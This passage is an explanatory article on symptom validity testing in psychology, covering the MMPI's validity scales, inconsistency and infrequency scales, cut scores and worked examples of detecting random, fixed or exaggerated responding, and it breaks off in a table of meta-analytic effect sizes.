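# Symptom validity testing: how psychologists detect distorted self-report, and what carries over to AI models

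## What does symptom validity testing look for?

Symptom validity testing checks whether people's accounts of their own symptoms are credible enough to interpret. Psychologists use it with patients, people who claim compensation or disability benefits, and defendants in criminal cases. Many of the checks are validity scales, which are questionnaire items or scoring rules that measure how a person answered rather than what the person is like. Researchers have also begun to give such questionnaires to AI language models, whose statements about themselves are also hard to verify.

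Suppose a falling crate knocks out a warehouse worker for a few seconds. A year later he reports headaches, poor memory and low mood, and he applies for compensation. His brain scan is normal. A psychologist gives him a questionnaire, and he marks "true" beside nearly every statement that describes a problem. In legal evaluations, a higher estimate of psychological damage brings a higher payment, according to *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, a 2019 study. The worker may be describing his problems accurately, he may be exaggerating them, or he may have stopped reading the statements partway through. Any of these could produce the same high scores.

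Other evidence often fails to settle the matter. Disability claims sometimes rest on self-report with few or no medical signs, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015). Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021) report in *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* that people who have never had a brain injury have the symptoms associated with concussion about as often, and as severely, by their own account, as people who have had one. They add that most people recover from a mild concussion within days or weeks, but a very small percentage of adults go on reporting symptoms even when tests of their abilities come out normal, so the worker's story is unusual but possible. They also note that doctors generally write down what patients tell them without checking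 it, so his medical file may add little. The psychologist can't rely on an impression from the interview either, because in the studies that Sweet and colleagues cite, clinicians' unaided judgements of credibility were poor, and sometimes no better than chance.

### Three ways for self-report to go wrong

Ben-Porath and Tellegen (2020), in *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual*, classify threats to a questionnaire's results by the role that item content plays. One such threat is non-content-based responding, which means answering without regard to what the items say. A person may leave items blank, answer at random, or give the same answer, such as "true", to every item. Poor reading, confusion and lack of cooperation can all cause it, according to the University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), a set of training slides.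 If the warehouse worker ticked "true" throughout, he would score high on every scale that counts "true" answers as symptoms, whether or not he wanted to look ill.

People who read and understand the items can still give distorted answers. Over-reporting means describing more or worse problems than one has, and under-reporting means denying or playing down problems one does have. Neither term implies a purpose. Someone in great distress may overstate symptoms while seeking help, and someone with little insight may sincerely deny a problem that is obvious to everyone else.

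The setting hints at the likely direction of distortion, since people can benefit from appearing ill in an injury claim and healthy in a custody dispute or job application. But examinees can exaggerate memory problems while denying psychological ones, as Sweet and colleagues point out, and some play down difficulties from before an accident so that the accident appears to explain all their current problems.

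Two narrower terms do involve purpose. Feigning is the deliberate fabrication or gross exaggeration of symptoms, whatever the motive. Malingering is feigning for an external incentive, such as getting compensation or avoiding military service or prosecution. A high questionnaire score is seldom direct evidence of intention or motive, so psychologists look for further evidence before they call it malingering.

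### Symptom tests and performance tests

The warehouse worker complains of a poor memory, and the psychologist will probably test his memory as well as ask about it. The worker could distort both his answers and his test scores. A symptom validity test (SVT) checks whether the symptoms a person reports are credible, for example if the worker says he forgets his children's names. A performance validity test (PVT) checks whether scores on tests of ability, such as memory or attention, reflect what the person can do. The psychologist could use one if the worker recalled only two words from a list of fifteen. The Institute of Medicine explains that neither kind of test measures the symptom or the ability itself.

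Some SVTs and PVTs are stand-alone tests, such as the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (an SVT) and the Test of Memory Malingering (a PVT). Others, called embedded scales, are part of instruments that have another main purpose.

Before 2012, many writers used "symptom validity test" for both kinds, which can confuse readers of older papers. That year, the neuropsychologist Glenn Larrabee proposed the present division. Within about two years, nearly three quarters of North American neuropsychologists preferred the term PVT for checks on performance, according to a survey that Sweet and colleagues cite. A person who fails one kind of test will not necessarily fail the other, so a psychologist who has checked only the worker's memory scores has learned little about his reports of pain.

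Failing either kind of test does not by itself prove malingering, and passing does not prove that the symptoms are genuine, according to *Causal attribution in forensic psychological injury*, a 2026 paper. Sweet and colleagues give an example of a misleading pass: a person who no longer has symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder may describe them accurately from memory and so appear credible.

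### The MMPI and its validity scales

Several of the best-studied validity scales belong to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire in which people mark statements about themselves as true or false. The psychologist Starke Hathaway and the physician J. C. McKinley developed it to help diagnose patients at the University of Minnesota's hospitals and published it in 1943. It worked poorly for diagnosis, but later users used it to describe personality and psychological problems more broadly. By the 1980s it had become the most widely used measure of its kind in the world, according to the *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Manual for Administration, Scoring, and Interpretation* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020).

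The MMPI-2 followed in 1989, with 567 statements and a new, national reference group for comparing each person's answers. The MMPI-2-RF ("Restructured Form"), released in 2008, kept 338 of those statements and reorganised the scales. Many of its scale abbreviations end in "-r". The current version, the MMPI-3 (2020), has 335 statements, 263 of them from the MMPI-2-RF, and a reference group of 810 men and 810 women in the United States. Ben-Porath and Tellegen hold that findings about the MMPI-2-RF carry over to the MMPI-3. They base this on extensive comparisons of the two versions, though they wrote both.

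The MMPI has had validity scales from the beginning. The 1943 scales covered unanswered items, answers that few people give, and claims of improbable virtue. The MMPI-3 has ten validity scales, and Pearson, its distributor, also lists a count of unanswered items called Cannot Say.

| Kind of distortion | MMPI-3 scale | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content-based | Cannot Say (CNS) | Items without a usable answer |
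| Non-content-based | Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) | Random answering |
| Non-content-based | True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) | Fixed answering, "true" or "false" regardless of content |
| Non-content-based | Combined Response Inconsistency (CRIN) | Random and fixed inconsistency taken together |
| Over-reporting | Infrequent Responses (F) | Answers rare in the general population |
| Over-reporting | Infrequent Psychopathology Responses (Fp) | Answers rare among psychiatric patients |
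| Over-reporting | Infrequent Somatic Responses (Fs) | Bodily complaints rare among medical patients |
| Over-reporting | Symptom Validity Scale (FBS) | Bodily and cognitive complaints that lack credibility |
| Over-reporting | Response Bias Scale (RBS) | Exaggerated memory complaints |
| Under-reporting | Uncommon Virtues (L) | Moral qualities that people rarely claim |
| Under-reporting | Adjustment Validity (K) | Claims of unusually good psychological adjustment |

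The initials FBS come from the scale's earlier name, the Fake Bad Scale. Despite its present name, it is only one of several scales used as symptom validity tests.

Psychologists protect the content of such tests because the checks work best on people who do not know them, so the sample items here and in later sections are invented. An item like those on Fs might read, "My left hand goes numb whenever I hear music."

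A raw count of such answers means little until one knows how many most people give. The MMPI therefore converts raw scores into T scores, on which the reference group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. For the validity scales the conversion is linear:

T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the reference group gives 3 rare answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a person who gives 9 has a T score of 80, three standard deviations above the mean. On the substantive scales, which measure traits and symptoms such as depression, most people score low and a few score very high. The shape of this skew differs from scale to scale, so Ben-Porath and Tellegen use an adjusted conversion for these scales, the uniform T score, which makes a given T score correspond to about the same percentile on each. The validity scales lack this adjustment, so a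 T score of 80 may be rarer on one of them than on another.

Psychologists read the validity scales before the substantive scales because researchers worked out what a high depression score means by studying people who described themselves accurately. When the warehouse worker's validity scales indicate random answering, that research no longer applies to him, and his depression score may mean nothing. Other broad questionnaires, such as the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI), also have validity scales.

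### Cut scores, sensitivity and specificity

Test developers choose a cut score, the score at which a result counts as a failure. Sensitivity and specificity describe how well the cut score works. Sensitivity is the share of distorted responders the test flags, and specificity is the share of genuine responders it passes.

Suppose researchers give an over-reporting scale to 100 people who are exaggerating and 100 genuine patients who answer honestly. At a cut score of T = 80, 60 of the exaggerators and 10 of the patients fail, so sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 90%. Lowering the cut score to 70 might catch 80 exaggerators but also fail 25 patients, which would raise sensitivity to 80% and reduce specificity to 75%. On any one scale, moving the cut score to increase one reduces the other.

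Sweet and colleagues report that developers commonly aim for a specificity of at least 90% so that few genuine patients fail. As a result, many people who distort their answers pass. In the example, 40 of the 100 exaggerators pass at the stricter cut score, so a pass is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. The right balance also depends on the setting, since a wrongful failure can cost a claimant his income while a wrongful pass costs an insurer money. For that reason, Sweet and colleagues repeat earlier advice to publish accuracy figures for a range of cut scores. What a failure implies about a particular person also depends on the base rate, the share of people in that setting who distort their answers.

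### From "effort" and "malingering" to validity

For a long time, most psychologists used these checks only in forensic evaluations, which address legal or administrative questions. They assumed that patients who came for treatment wanted accurate answers and would give accurate information. *Validity Assessment in Clinical Settings* (Schroeder and Martin, 2022) describes how research undermined this assumption. Researchers found invalid results in ordinary clinics too, though less often than in legal cases. In a 2001 study by Paul Green and colleagues, invalid responding explained about half of the variance in cognitive test scores, while education explained 11% and age 4%. The patients in that study were compensation claimants, so the figure may not hold in an ordinary clinic.

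Professional bodies gradually extended the duty to check whether results are valid. The National Academy of Neuropsychology called validity assessment medically necessary in 2005, and the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology issued its first consensus statement in 2009. The latter's 2021 update goes furthest, requiring all clinical and forensic evaluations to actively address validity. Twenty specialists, whom the academy picked for their scholarly work on validity assessment, worked on the text for almost two years and approved it unanimously. One of them was Ben-Porath, co-author of the MMPI-3. The statement is therefore good evidence of what specialists in the field agree on, but weaker evidence that outsiders would agree. Practice has moved the same way, however. In surveys of neuropsychologists that Sweet and colleagues cite, the share who used neither SVTs nor PVTs in clinical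 work fell from 7.3% in 2015 to 2.8% in 2020.

The vocabulary changed as well. In 2009 many psychologists still spoke of "effort tests", and some used "malingering" for almost any invalid result. Sweet and colleagues object to "effort" because it runs along a continuum, while a validity test sorts results into pass and fail. They also point out that a person who deliberately picks wrong answers may be working hard at it, so "poor effort" can be the wrong description. Calling a failed test "malingering" implies an intention and a motive that the score alone rarely establishes. Sweet and colleagues searched a database of psychological literature for documents on neuropsychology that used each term. Between 2012 and 2020 the yearly count fell from 62 to 29 for "effort" and from 125 to 57 for "malingering", and it rose from 7 to 67 for "performance validity".

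Along with the new vocabulary, psychologists began to use failed tests differently. In a forensic case, Schroeder and Martin write, the psychologist asks what the failure implies about the examinee and the claim. In a clinic, the psychologist still has to treat the patient but can't rely on the patient's other test results to guide treatment. Taking those results at face value could mean telling a healthy person that he has a degenerative brain disease, prescribing drugs he does not need, or advising him to stop driving.

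## How can a questionnaire tell that its questions were ignored?

The warehouse worker marked "true" beside nearly every statement that describes a problem. Before asking whether he has those problems, the psychologist needs to know whether he read the statements. A single answer can't show this, because "true" is a possible answer to any item, but two answers together can help. If he marks "true" beside "I tire easily" and "false" beside "I run out of energy sooner than most people", he probably answered at least one of them without regard to what it said.

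The MMPI-2 introduced two scales that count such contradictions, Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) for random answering and True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) for fixed answering. Tellegen had earlier built similar scales for another personality test, the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire. Ben-Porath and Tellegen describe how the developers chose the item pairs for the MMPI-2 scales. They examined the correlations between all 567 items, which form about 160,000 possible pairs, and kept pairs that correlated strongly and could be answered in a contradictory way. Correlation alone was not enough. People who worry a lot tend to sleep badly, so an item about worry and an item about sleep would correlate, but a worrier who sleeps well has not contradicted himself.

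For some pairs of items, only one combination of answers counts as a contradiction. A person can truthfully say that he often has headaches but not every day, but he can't truthfully say that he has them every day but not often. Pitta (2016), in *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form VRIN-R, TRIN-R, CRIN*, describes further requirements for the MMPI-A-RF, the restructured form for adolescents. The contradictory combination had to be rarer than it would be if the two answers were unrelated, and no item could appear in more than one pair, so that one careless mark wouldn't count as several contradictions. Ben-Porath and Tellegen used a similar method for the MMPI-3.

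### A worked example

Suppose a questionnaire contains 40 pairs of statements with similar meanings, and answering "true" to one and "false" to the other counts as a contradiction. A careful person contradicts himself on about 8% of the pairs, or about 3, because he slips, changes his mind or misreads an ambiguous word. Someone who tosses a coin for every item contradicts himself on 20 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. If 10 or more contradictions count as a failure, about one careful person in 1,000 fails and about one coin-tosser in 3,000 passes, assuming that a contradiction on one pair does not make another more likely.

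People who answer carefully at first and then give up are harder to detect. If they toss a coin for only the last quarter of the items, and the pairs are scattered at random through the booklet, more than half of the pairs fall entirely within the part they answered carefully. Such people average between 10 and 11 contradictions, and about a third of them pass.

### Answering "true" to everything

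Someone who marks "true" beside every statement contradicts himself on none of these 40 pairs, so he looks more consistent than the careful person. Psychologists call the tendency to agree regardless of content acquiescence, and the opposite tendency counter-acquiescence. The textbook chapter *Acquiescence Bias* reports that Cronbach noticed in 1942 that some people chose "true" more often than others on a true-false test. *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (Messick, 1966) explains that researchers at first understood acquiescence as people's tendency to agree with items they don't know how to answer. On that view, a person can acquiesce without wanting to mislead.

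In the 1960s psychologists disputed how much of the MMPI this habit explained. Pitta recounts that Jackson and Messick attributed three quarters of the scales' shared variance in hospital and college samples to acquiescence and the wish to give desirable answers. Block replied in 1965 that the two main dimensions of MMPI scores correlated with information from outside the test, which an answering habit would not explain. A psychologist can use TRIN to check for a strong habit in an individual, though it does not settle that dispute.

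TRIN uses pairs with opposite content, such as "My appetite is good" and "My appetite is poor". On the adolescent MMPI-A, answering "true" to both adds a point and answering "false" to both subtracts one. The scoring then converts any T score below 50 to the score equally far above 50 and adds a letter for the direction, so 40 becomes 60F. Here too, some pairs count in only one direction, since someone with an average appetite could honestly answer "false" to both statements. The TRIN scale of the MMPI-A-RF has eight pairs that count when both answers are "true" and five that count when both are "false".

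Suppose the invented questionnaire also has 20 pairs of opposite statements, and contradictions in either direction count on each pair. The last column adds up all contradictions without subtracting any. The Combined Response Inconsistency scale (CRIN) of the MMPI-3 works this way.

| How the person answers | 40 similar pairs (as on VRIN) | 20 opposite pairs, net score (as on TRIN) | All 60 pairs (as on CRIN) |
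|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully and honestly | about 3 | about 0 | about 5 |
| By tossing a coin | about 20 | about 0 | about 30 |
| "True" to everything | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| "False" to everything | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Carefully but falsely | about 3 | about 0 | about 5 |

The coin-tosser's double "trues" and double "falses" cancel out on the opposite pairs, leaving a net score near zero, so a test needs both kinds of scale. CRIN can help when someone mixes the two habits, for example by answering at random for a while and then marking "true" to the end, because each separate score may stay moderate while the total is high. The MMPI-A-RF was the first form to include CRIN. It cut VRIN from 50 pairs to 27 and TRIN from 24 to 13, and added CRIN, which uses all 40 pairs, to support the shortened scales.

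TRIN also helps interpret the warehouse worker's answers. If he also marked "true" for the statements that deny problems, his TRIN score will be high and his symptom scores will mean little. If he marked those statements "false", he was following the content, and the psychologist still has to find out whether his answers are accurate.

### Consistent answers can be false

The careful liar in the table gets the same scores as the honest person. A healthy claimant pretending to be depressed can compare each statement with his idea of a depressed person, much as a patient compares it with his own experience. Applying the same rule to every item keeps either person's answers consistent. If the pairs are sound, someone who reads every item and answers truthfully will seldom contradict himself. Consistency is therefore necessary for a truthful set of answers but not sufficient, because many false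 descriptions are equally consistent.

Pitta cites a 1992 study of the MMPI-2 by Wetter and colleagues in which scores on the VRIN scale rose with random answering but not with over-reporting. Gallen and Berry counted this as an advantage in 1996. If scores rose with both, a psychologist couldn't tell from a high score whether the person had exaggerated or had not read the questions.

### Random answers inserted into real protocols

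On the MMPI-2-RF, a T score of 80 or more on VRIN or TRIN invalidates a person's completed set of answers. The MMPI-A manual sets the limit at 75, but specialists commonly recommend 80 and advise caution from 70 to 79.

To test such limits, researchers need protocols with a known number of random answers. One way to get them is to ask people to answer at random. In *Detection of Random Responding on the MMPI-2* (1991), Berry, Wetter and colleagues studied 180 college students. Five groups answered the first 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 questions normally, then filled in the rest of the answer sheet at random after the researchers took away their booklets. VRIN separated random from valid answers best at a raw score of 14, close to the manual's limit of 13 (a T score of 80). In 1992, Paolo and Ryan found that 87% of random protocols failed at the manual's limit and 97% of patients' protocols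 passed.

Other researchers use a computer to replace some of the answers in real completed questionnaires. In *An Evaluation of the MMPI-2 and MMPI-A True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) Scales* (2006), Handel, Arnau and colleagues changed 10% to 50% of the answers to "true" or to "false". Their results supported limits at or near those in the manuals, assuming that about one person in eleven answers "true" or "false" regardless of the question. *Psychometric functioning of the MMPI-2-RF VRIN-r and TRIN-r scales* (2010), by Handel, Ben-Porath, Tellegen and Archer, also supported the recommended limits for the MMPI-2-RF, though Ben-Porath and Tellegen had written that test.

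Pitta's results for adolescents are less encouraging. She took 1,215 protocols from the MMPI-A-RF's reference group, all of which had passed the other validity checks, and replaced a growing share of their answers with random ones. The table gives the percentage of protocols that reached each T score on VRIN.

| Answers replaced at random | T ≥ 65 | T ≥ 70 | T ≥ 75 | T ≥ 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
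| None | 5.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17.2% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 45.4% | 26.7% | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| 80% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 28.6% | 15.6% |
| All | 73.7% | 55.1% | 36.5% | 20.9% |

At a limit of 80, nearly four in five completely random protocols pass the short scale. The invented scale caught far more, partly because it had more pairs and counted two of the four possible answer combinations on each. When only one combination counts, someone answering by coin toss is inconsistent on an average of a quarter of the pairs instead of half. Real people also differ in how consistent they are when they pay attention, so the limit has to be higher. The older MMPI-A version, with 50 pairs, identified 36.7% of the completely random protocols at a limit of 80 and 60.4% at 75. A lower limit would catch more random protocols on the short scale, but at 65 it would also fail 5.5% of the unaltered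 protocols.

Fixed answering, where someone gives the same answer whatever the question, is easier to detect. When Pitta replaced half the answers with "true", most of the completed questionnaires scored at least 80 on the new TRIN scale. With a cutoff of 65, every questionnaire failed once she had replaced 70% of the answers.

All of these studies used earlier forms of the test. Pearson's *MMPI-3 References by Topic* (2025) lists 15 validity-scale studies, and none of their titles mentions random or fixed answering. Apart from the evidence in the MMPI-3's own manual, support for its inconsistency scales therefore comes largely from their resemblance to the older ones.

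### What undetected random answers do to the other scores

Random answers distort the substantive scales well before most protocols fail. On an invented 20-item depression scale, the reference group averages 3 symptoms, with a standard deviation of 3. A healthy person who reports 2 symptoms has a T score of about 47. If coin tosses replace half his answers, he reports on average 5 symptoms on those items and 1 on the rest, and his T score rises to 60. A severely depressed person who would have reported 16 symptoms reports 13 on average when half his answers are random, so his T score falls from about 93 to 83. The scale therefore distinguishes less well between healthy and depressed people.

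Pitta found this loss in real data. She compared the MMPI-A-RF scores of 460 adolescents from a forensic outpatient sample with their parents' and their own ratings of their behaviour. The correlations weakened as she inserted more random answers. Yet in her reference group, about 94% of the protocols with half their answers randomized scored below 80 on VRIN, and 73% scored below 70. A passing VRIN score is therefore weak evidence that a person read the whole questionnaire.

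Blank items distort scores in a different way, because the scoring treats a blank as a symptom the person does not have. When Pitta deleted half the answers, the average T score on Demoralization, a scale of general unhappiness, fell from 51.3 to 43.2. An examinee who skips many questions can therefore look healthier than average. Psychologists use the Cannot Say count to detect this problem. Specialists generally regard up to 10 blanks on the MMPI-A as harmless and more than 30 as invalidating, but they disagree about counts in between.

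### Innocent causes

Inconsistent answers can have innocent causes besides poor reading and confusion. One is a limited command of the language, according to *Inconsistent responding on the MMPI-2-RF and uncooperative attitude* (2018). Pitta adds poor eyesight, fatigue, boredom and losing one's place on the answer sheet. Someone who skips a line early on may read every later item and answer it honestly, yet produce a set of answers that looks random.

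Some groups have very high failure rates. In *Inconsistent Responding in a Criminal Forensic Setting*, Gu, Reddy and colleagues (2017) studied defendants who were being treated to make them fit to stand trial, and found that 31% had a T score of 80 or more on VRIN or TRIN. Severe mental illness, low cognitive ability or a lack of interest in the evaluation could explain many of these results. Ordinary examinees also answer at random, though usually less often. In a 1997 study by Baer and colleagues that Pitta cites, 73% of adolescents admitted to at least one random answer on the MMPI-A. Their most common reasons were trouble choosing an answer or understanding an item, rather than trouble paying attention.

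Fixed answering is more suspicious. Pitta reports that Ben-Porath and Archer consider it almost always deliberate, except in some severely ill people who keep repeating the same response. A psychologist cannot tell the cause from the score, but can test the person's reading beforehand and note how long the questionnaire takes. The MMPI-A should take at least 40 minutes, so a much faster finish suggests that the adolescent did not read it properly.

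In the MMPI-3 manual, Ben-Porath and Tellegen put Cannot Say and the three inconsistency scales first in the guide to interpretation, before over-reporting, under-reporting and the substantive scales. Answers given without regard to content can distort the other validity scales too. On the MMPI-2, for example, "false" was the virtuous answer to all 15 items of the L scale, so a person who marked "false" throughout would appear improbably virtuous. The MMPI-2-RF version of the scale reduced this risk by making "true" the virtuous answer on 3 of its 14 items. Random answering also raises scores on the scales that count rare symptoms, so a psychologist who looked at those first might mistake a claimant who reads little English for one who is exaggerating.

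## How do rarely endorsed items detect exaggerated symptoms?

A psychologist may catch a person feigning illness if he claims symptoms that real patients seldom have. A healthy person pretending to be ill has to guess which symptoms belong to the illness, and he tends to claim too many, including some that are too strange. This may expose him even if he reads every statement and invents his answers carefully enough to pass the inconsistency scales. Counting rare symptoms is the most successful way to detect feigned mental disorder, according to *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*.

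An infrequency scale consists of items that few people endorse, where endorsing an item means giving the answer that adds a point to the scale. An invented example is "When I am sad, I lose my sense of smell." A depressed patient knows from experience that this does not happen to him, but a healthy person imagining depression may find it plausible. A single endorsement proves little, because some people do have each rare symptom, so psychologists look at how many a person endorses. The method depends on people not knowing which symptoms patients actually have, and simulators whom researchers have educated beforehand are harder to tell from patients, as *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* reports.

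### A scale for catching carelessness

Hathaway and McKinley built the MMPI's original infrequency scale, F, to detect answering and recording errors, not exaggerated symptoms. People took the early MMPI by sorting 550 cards, each with one statement, into piles for "true", "false" and "cannot say", and someone then copied the result onto a record sheet. Mistakes could happen at either step. The original manual attributes a high F score to carelessness, poor comprehension or recording errors, and adds that it "has no other known interpretation" (quoted in Ben-Porath, Greve and colleagues, 2009, *The MMPI-2 Symptom Validity Scale (FBS) Is an Empirically Validated Measure*).

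F suited that purpose well because no more than 10% of the reference group had endorsed any one of its 64 items. A typical member endorsed six or fewer, while someone who sorted the cards at random would endorse about 32.

In 1946 Meehl and Hathaway wrote that F could also detect people who put themselves in a bad light, although it wasn't designed for that. Some later authors got this history wrong, including Butcher and Williams (2000), whose textbook says Hathaway and McKinley built F to catch exaggeration. Ben-Porath and colleagues corrected the error during a dispute with opponents who preferred F to a rival scale, the FBS, so they had a motive to play down F's origins. But they quote the manual directly, and Sharf, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of the MMPI-2-RF in Detecting Feigned Mental Disorders*, also describe F as originally a measure of carelessness.

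The recommended limit for F has risen over time. Hathaway and McKinley first set it at a T score of 70, then raised it to 80 in 1951. The 2001 edition of the MMPI-2 manual has separate limits for people outside treatment, outpatients and psychiatric inpatients. Simple arithmetic shows why one limit could not serve all three groups.

### Counting rare answers

Imagine a scale of 20 items. Each genuine patient has a 5% chance of endorsing any given item, and each exaggerator has a 30% chance. Genuine patients then endorse one item on average and exaggerators six. If endorsing one item makes a person no more likely to endorse another, the binomial distribution gives the share of each group at each score. A score of k is more likely among exaggerators than among genuine patients by a factor of

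(0.30 ÷ 0.05)^k × (0.70 ÷ 0.95)^(20 − k)

Each endorsed item multiplies the factor by 6, and each item the person does not endorse multiplies it by about 0.74.

| Items endorsed | Genuine patients | Exaggerators | Times as likely among exaggerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17.9% | 80 |
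| 5 or more | 0.3% | 76% | about 300 |

Nearly two thirds of genuine patients endorse at least one item, and a score of 3 is almost no evidence for or against exaggeration. A cut score of 5 identifies 76% of exaggerators and wrongly flags about 3 in 1,000 genuine patients, which is far more accurate than any single item.

### When the same patients have several rare symptoms

The calculation wrongly assumed that rare symptoms occur independently in genuine patients. A man who believes that strangers are following him may also hear voices and think that his food is poisoned.

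Suppose instead that one genuine patient in ten has a severe illness and endorses each item 30% of the time, as an exaggerator does. The other nine endorse each item about 2% of the time. The rate for every item is still 5% across all genuine patients, so a researcher who checked the items one by one would see no difference. But 7.6% of genuine patients now score 5 or more, about 30 times as many as before.

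Raising the cut score helps little. With a cut score of 9, only about 1% of genuine patients fail, but the scale detects just 11% of exaggerators. Because a tenth of the genuine patients answer exactly as exaggerators do, no score can be more than ten times as likely among exaggerators as among genuine patients. The setting matters even more than the cut score. On a hospital ward where half the patients are severely ill in this way, 38% of genuine patients would score 5 or more.

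F has this weakness. According to the textbook chapter *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, its developers chose items that were rarely endorsed by a reference group of 724 friends and relatives of patients at the University Hospitals in Minneapolis. They had excluded anyone under a doctor's care, so an answer that is rare in this group may be a sign of illness. Army psychologists had read rare answers that way in the First World War. The same chapter describes Woodworth's questionnaire for recruits, on which a "yes" to the question whether someone was trying to harm them was enough to prompt an interview.

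The MMPI-2 kept 60 of the F items, and 24 of them also count toward its scales for paranoid, disordered or bizarre thinking. In a sample of male veterans in psychiatric hospitals, nearly 60% had a T score of 65 or more on F, and a third had 80 or more. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider it implausible that so many were exaggerating. Some may have been, but a psychologist could not have identified them by their F scores.

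### Items that are rare among psychiatric patients too

In *An MMPI-2 Infrequent Response Scale for Use With Psychopathological Populations* (1995), Arbisi and Ben-Porath addressed the problem with the Infrequent Psychopathology scale, Fp, which consists of 27 MMPI-2 items that both psychiatric inpatients and the general reference group seldom endorsed. They proposed using Fp alongside F in settings where many people are seriously ill. Severe illness is a reasonable explanation for a high F score if the patient's Fp score is not high, but a weaker one if both scores are high.

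Among the hospitalised veterans, F correlated 0.85 with the MMPI-2's schizophrenia scale and 0.43 with its depression scale, while Fp correlated 0.45 and 0.05. Exaggeration could have produced some of F's high correlations, because people who exaggerate also score higher on the symptom scales. A better test would use very ill people who have nothing to gain from exaggerating.

*Evaluating Item Endorsement Rates for the MMPI-2-RF* (2017) comes close to that. It covers 438 patients whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity and who had no known incentive to over-report. On Fp-r, the revised version of Fp, 20 of the 21 items had endorsement rates of 20% or less, and 14 of those had rates below 10%. The patients endorsed the items on F-r more often. Fp-r had slightly higher specificity than F-r at every cut score.

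The remaining Fp-r item shows that an item's rarity can depend on who is answering. Overall, 23.7% of the patients endorsed it, but 43.3% of Hispanic and Latino patients did. The F scale had a similar problem. Its original reference group was entirely white and came from Minnesota in the late 1930s, and by 1989 several F items were no longer rare in the MMPI-2's national sample.

An infrequency scale can also pick up rare answers that have nothing to do with symptoms. The original Fp included four items from the L scale, which detects people claiming improbable virtue. Someone who denied every small fault could get a moderate score on a scale meant to detect exaggerated illness. Gass and Luis objected to these items in 2001, but Arbisi and colleagues found in 2003 that Fp worked better with them. Ben-Porath and Tellegen removed them from the MMPI-2-RF version because they wanted each scale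 to measure something distinct. They also moved three items to another scale, dropped two weak ones and added three, leaving 21 items.

Other scales sometimes outperform Fp. Ben-Porath and Tellegen cite a study in a correctional setting in which F did better. In another study, on feigned depression, both scales did worse than FB, a set of 40 rare items from the second part of the MMPI-2. Perhaps people feigning depression see no reason to claim bizarre experiences that are rare even on a psychiatric ward. The MMPI-2-RF therefore kept a general infrequency scale, F-r, beside Fp-r. It has 32 items, each endorsed by no more than 10% of men and no more than 10% of women in the national sample.

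### Bodily and memory complaints

The warehouse worker could exaggerate his headaches and poor memory heavily without claiming a single psychiatric symptom, and his Fp score would stay low.

Wygant and colleagues applied the reasoning behind Fp to medical patients when they developed the Infrequent Somatic Responses scale, Fs. Each of its 16 items describes a physical problem that no more than 25% of men and 25% of women reported in several large samples of such patients. This is a loose standard of rarity, because if 25% of patients endorsed each item, the average patient would endorse four of them.

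Rare bodily complaints also cluster to some extent. *Alexithymia, self-reported external gain expectations, and overreporting on symptom validity tests* reports an internal reliability of 0.71 for Fs in 308 patients. Internal reliability measures how closely people's answers to a scale's items correlate, and for 16 items this value implies an average correlation of about 0.13 between any two. The correlation in the invented scale was about 0.15 once a tenth of the patients were severely ill. Some of the 308 may have been exaggerating, which would also make their answers correlate, but the first calculation's assumption that items are independent is clearly too optimistic for real items.

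In 2007, Gervais and colleagues chose items for the Response Bias Scale (RBS) by comparing people in disability evaluations who had passed performance validity tests with people who had failed them, rather than by looking for rare complaints. They kept the 28 items that the two groups answered differently. An item could be quite common among patients and still qualify if people who failed the tests endorsed it more often. Ben-Porath and Tellegen report that the RBS was the MMPI-2-RF's most effective measure of exaggerated memory and concentration problems.

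With this method, researchers don't have to guess which symptoms exaggerators will report. But errors in the performance tests used to choose the items carry over to the RBS. If some people failed those tests because they were truly impaired or severely depressed, the scale may include items that describe their condition. A high RBS score and a failed performance test are also not fully independent evidence, because Gervais and colleagues chose the items for their association with such failures.

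| Scale | Items | How the developers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| F (original MMPI) | 64 | At most 10% of the Minnesota reference group endorsed each |
| FB (MMPI-2) | 40 | At most 20% of men and of women in the national sample endorsed each |
| Fp (MMPI-2) | 27 | Rare among psychiatric inpatients and in the national sample |
| F-r (MMPI-2-RF) | 32 | At most 10% of men and of women in the national sample endorsed each |
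| Fs (MMPI-2-RF) | 16 | At most 25% of men and of women in medical samples reported each |
| RBS (MMPI-2-RF) | 28 | People who failed performance validity tests answered differently |

### How well the scales work

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report accuracy as an effect size. This is the difference between the average scores of exaggerators and genuine responders, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The invented 20-item scale had an effect size of about 3 before the symptoms clustered, and real scales have much smaller ones.

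In *The detection of content-based invalid responding*, Ingram and Ternes (2016) pooled 25 studies of the MMPI-2-RF. Sharf and colleagues pooled 30 studies and grouped them by what people were feigning.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Scale | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingram and Ternes | Over-reporters and honest responders, all studies | Fp-r | 1.43 (highest of five scales) |
| Ingram and Ternes | Over-reporters and honest responders, all studies | FBS-r | 1.08 (lowest of five scales) |
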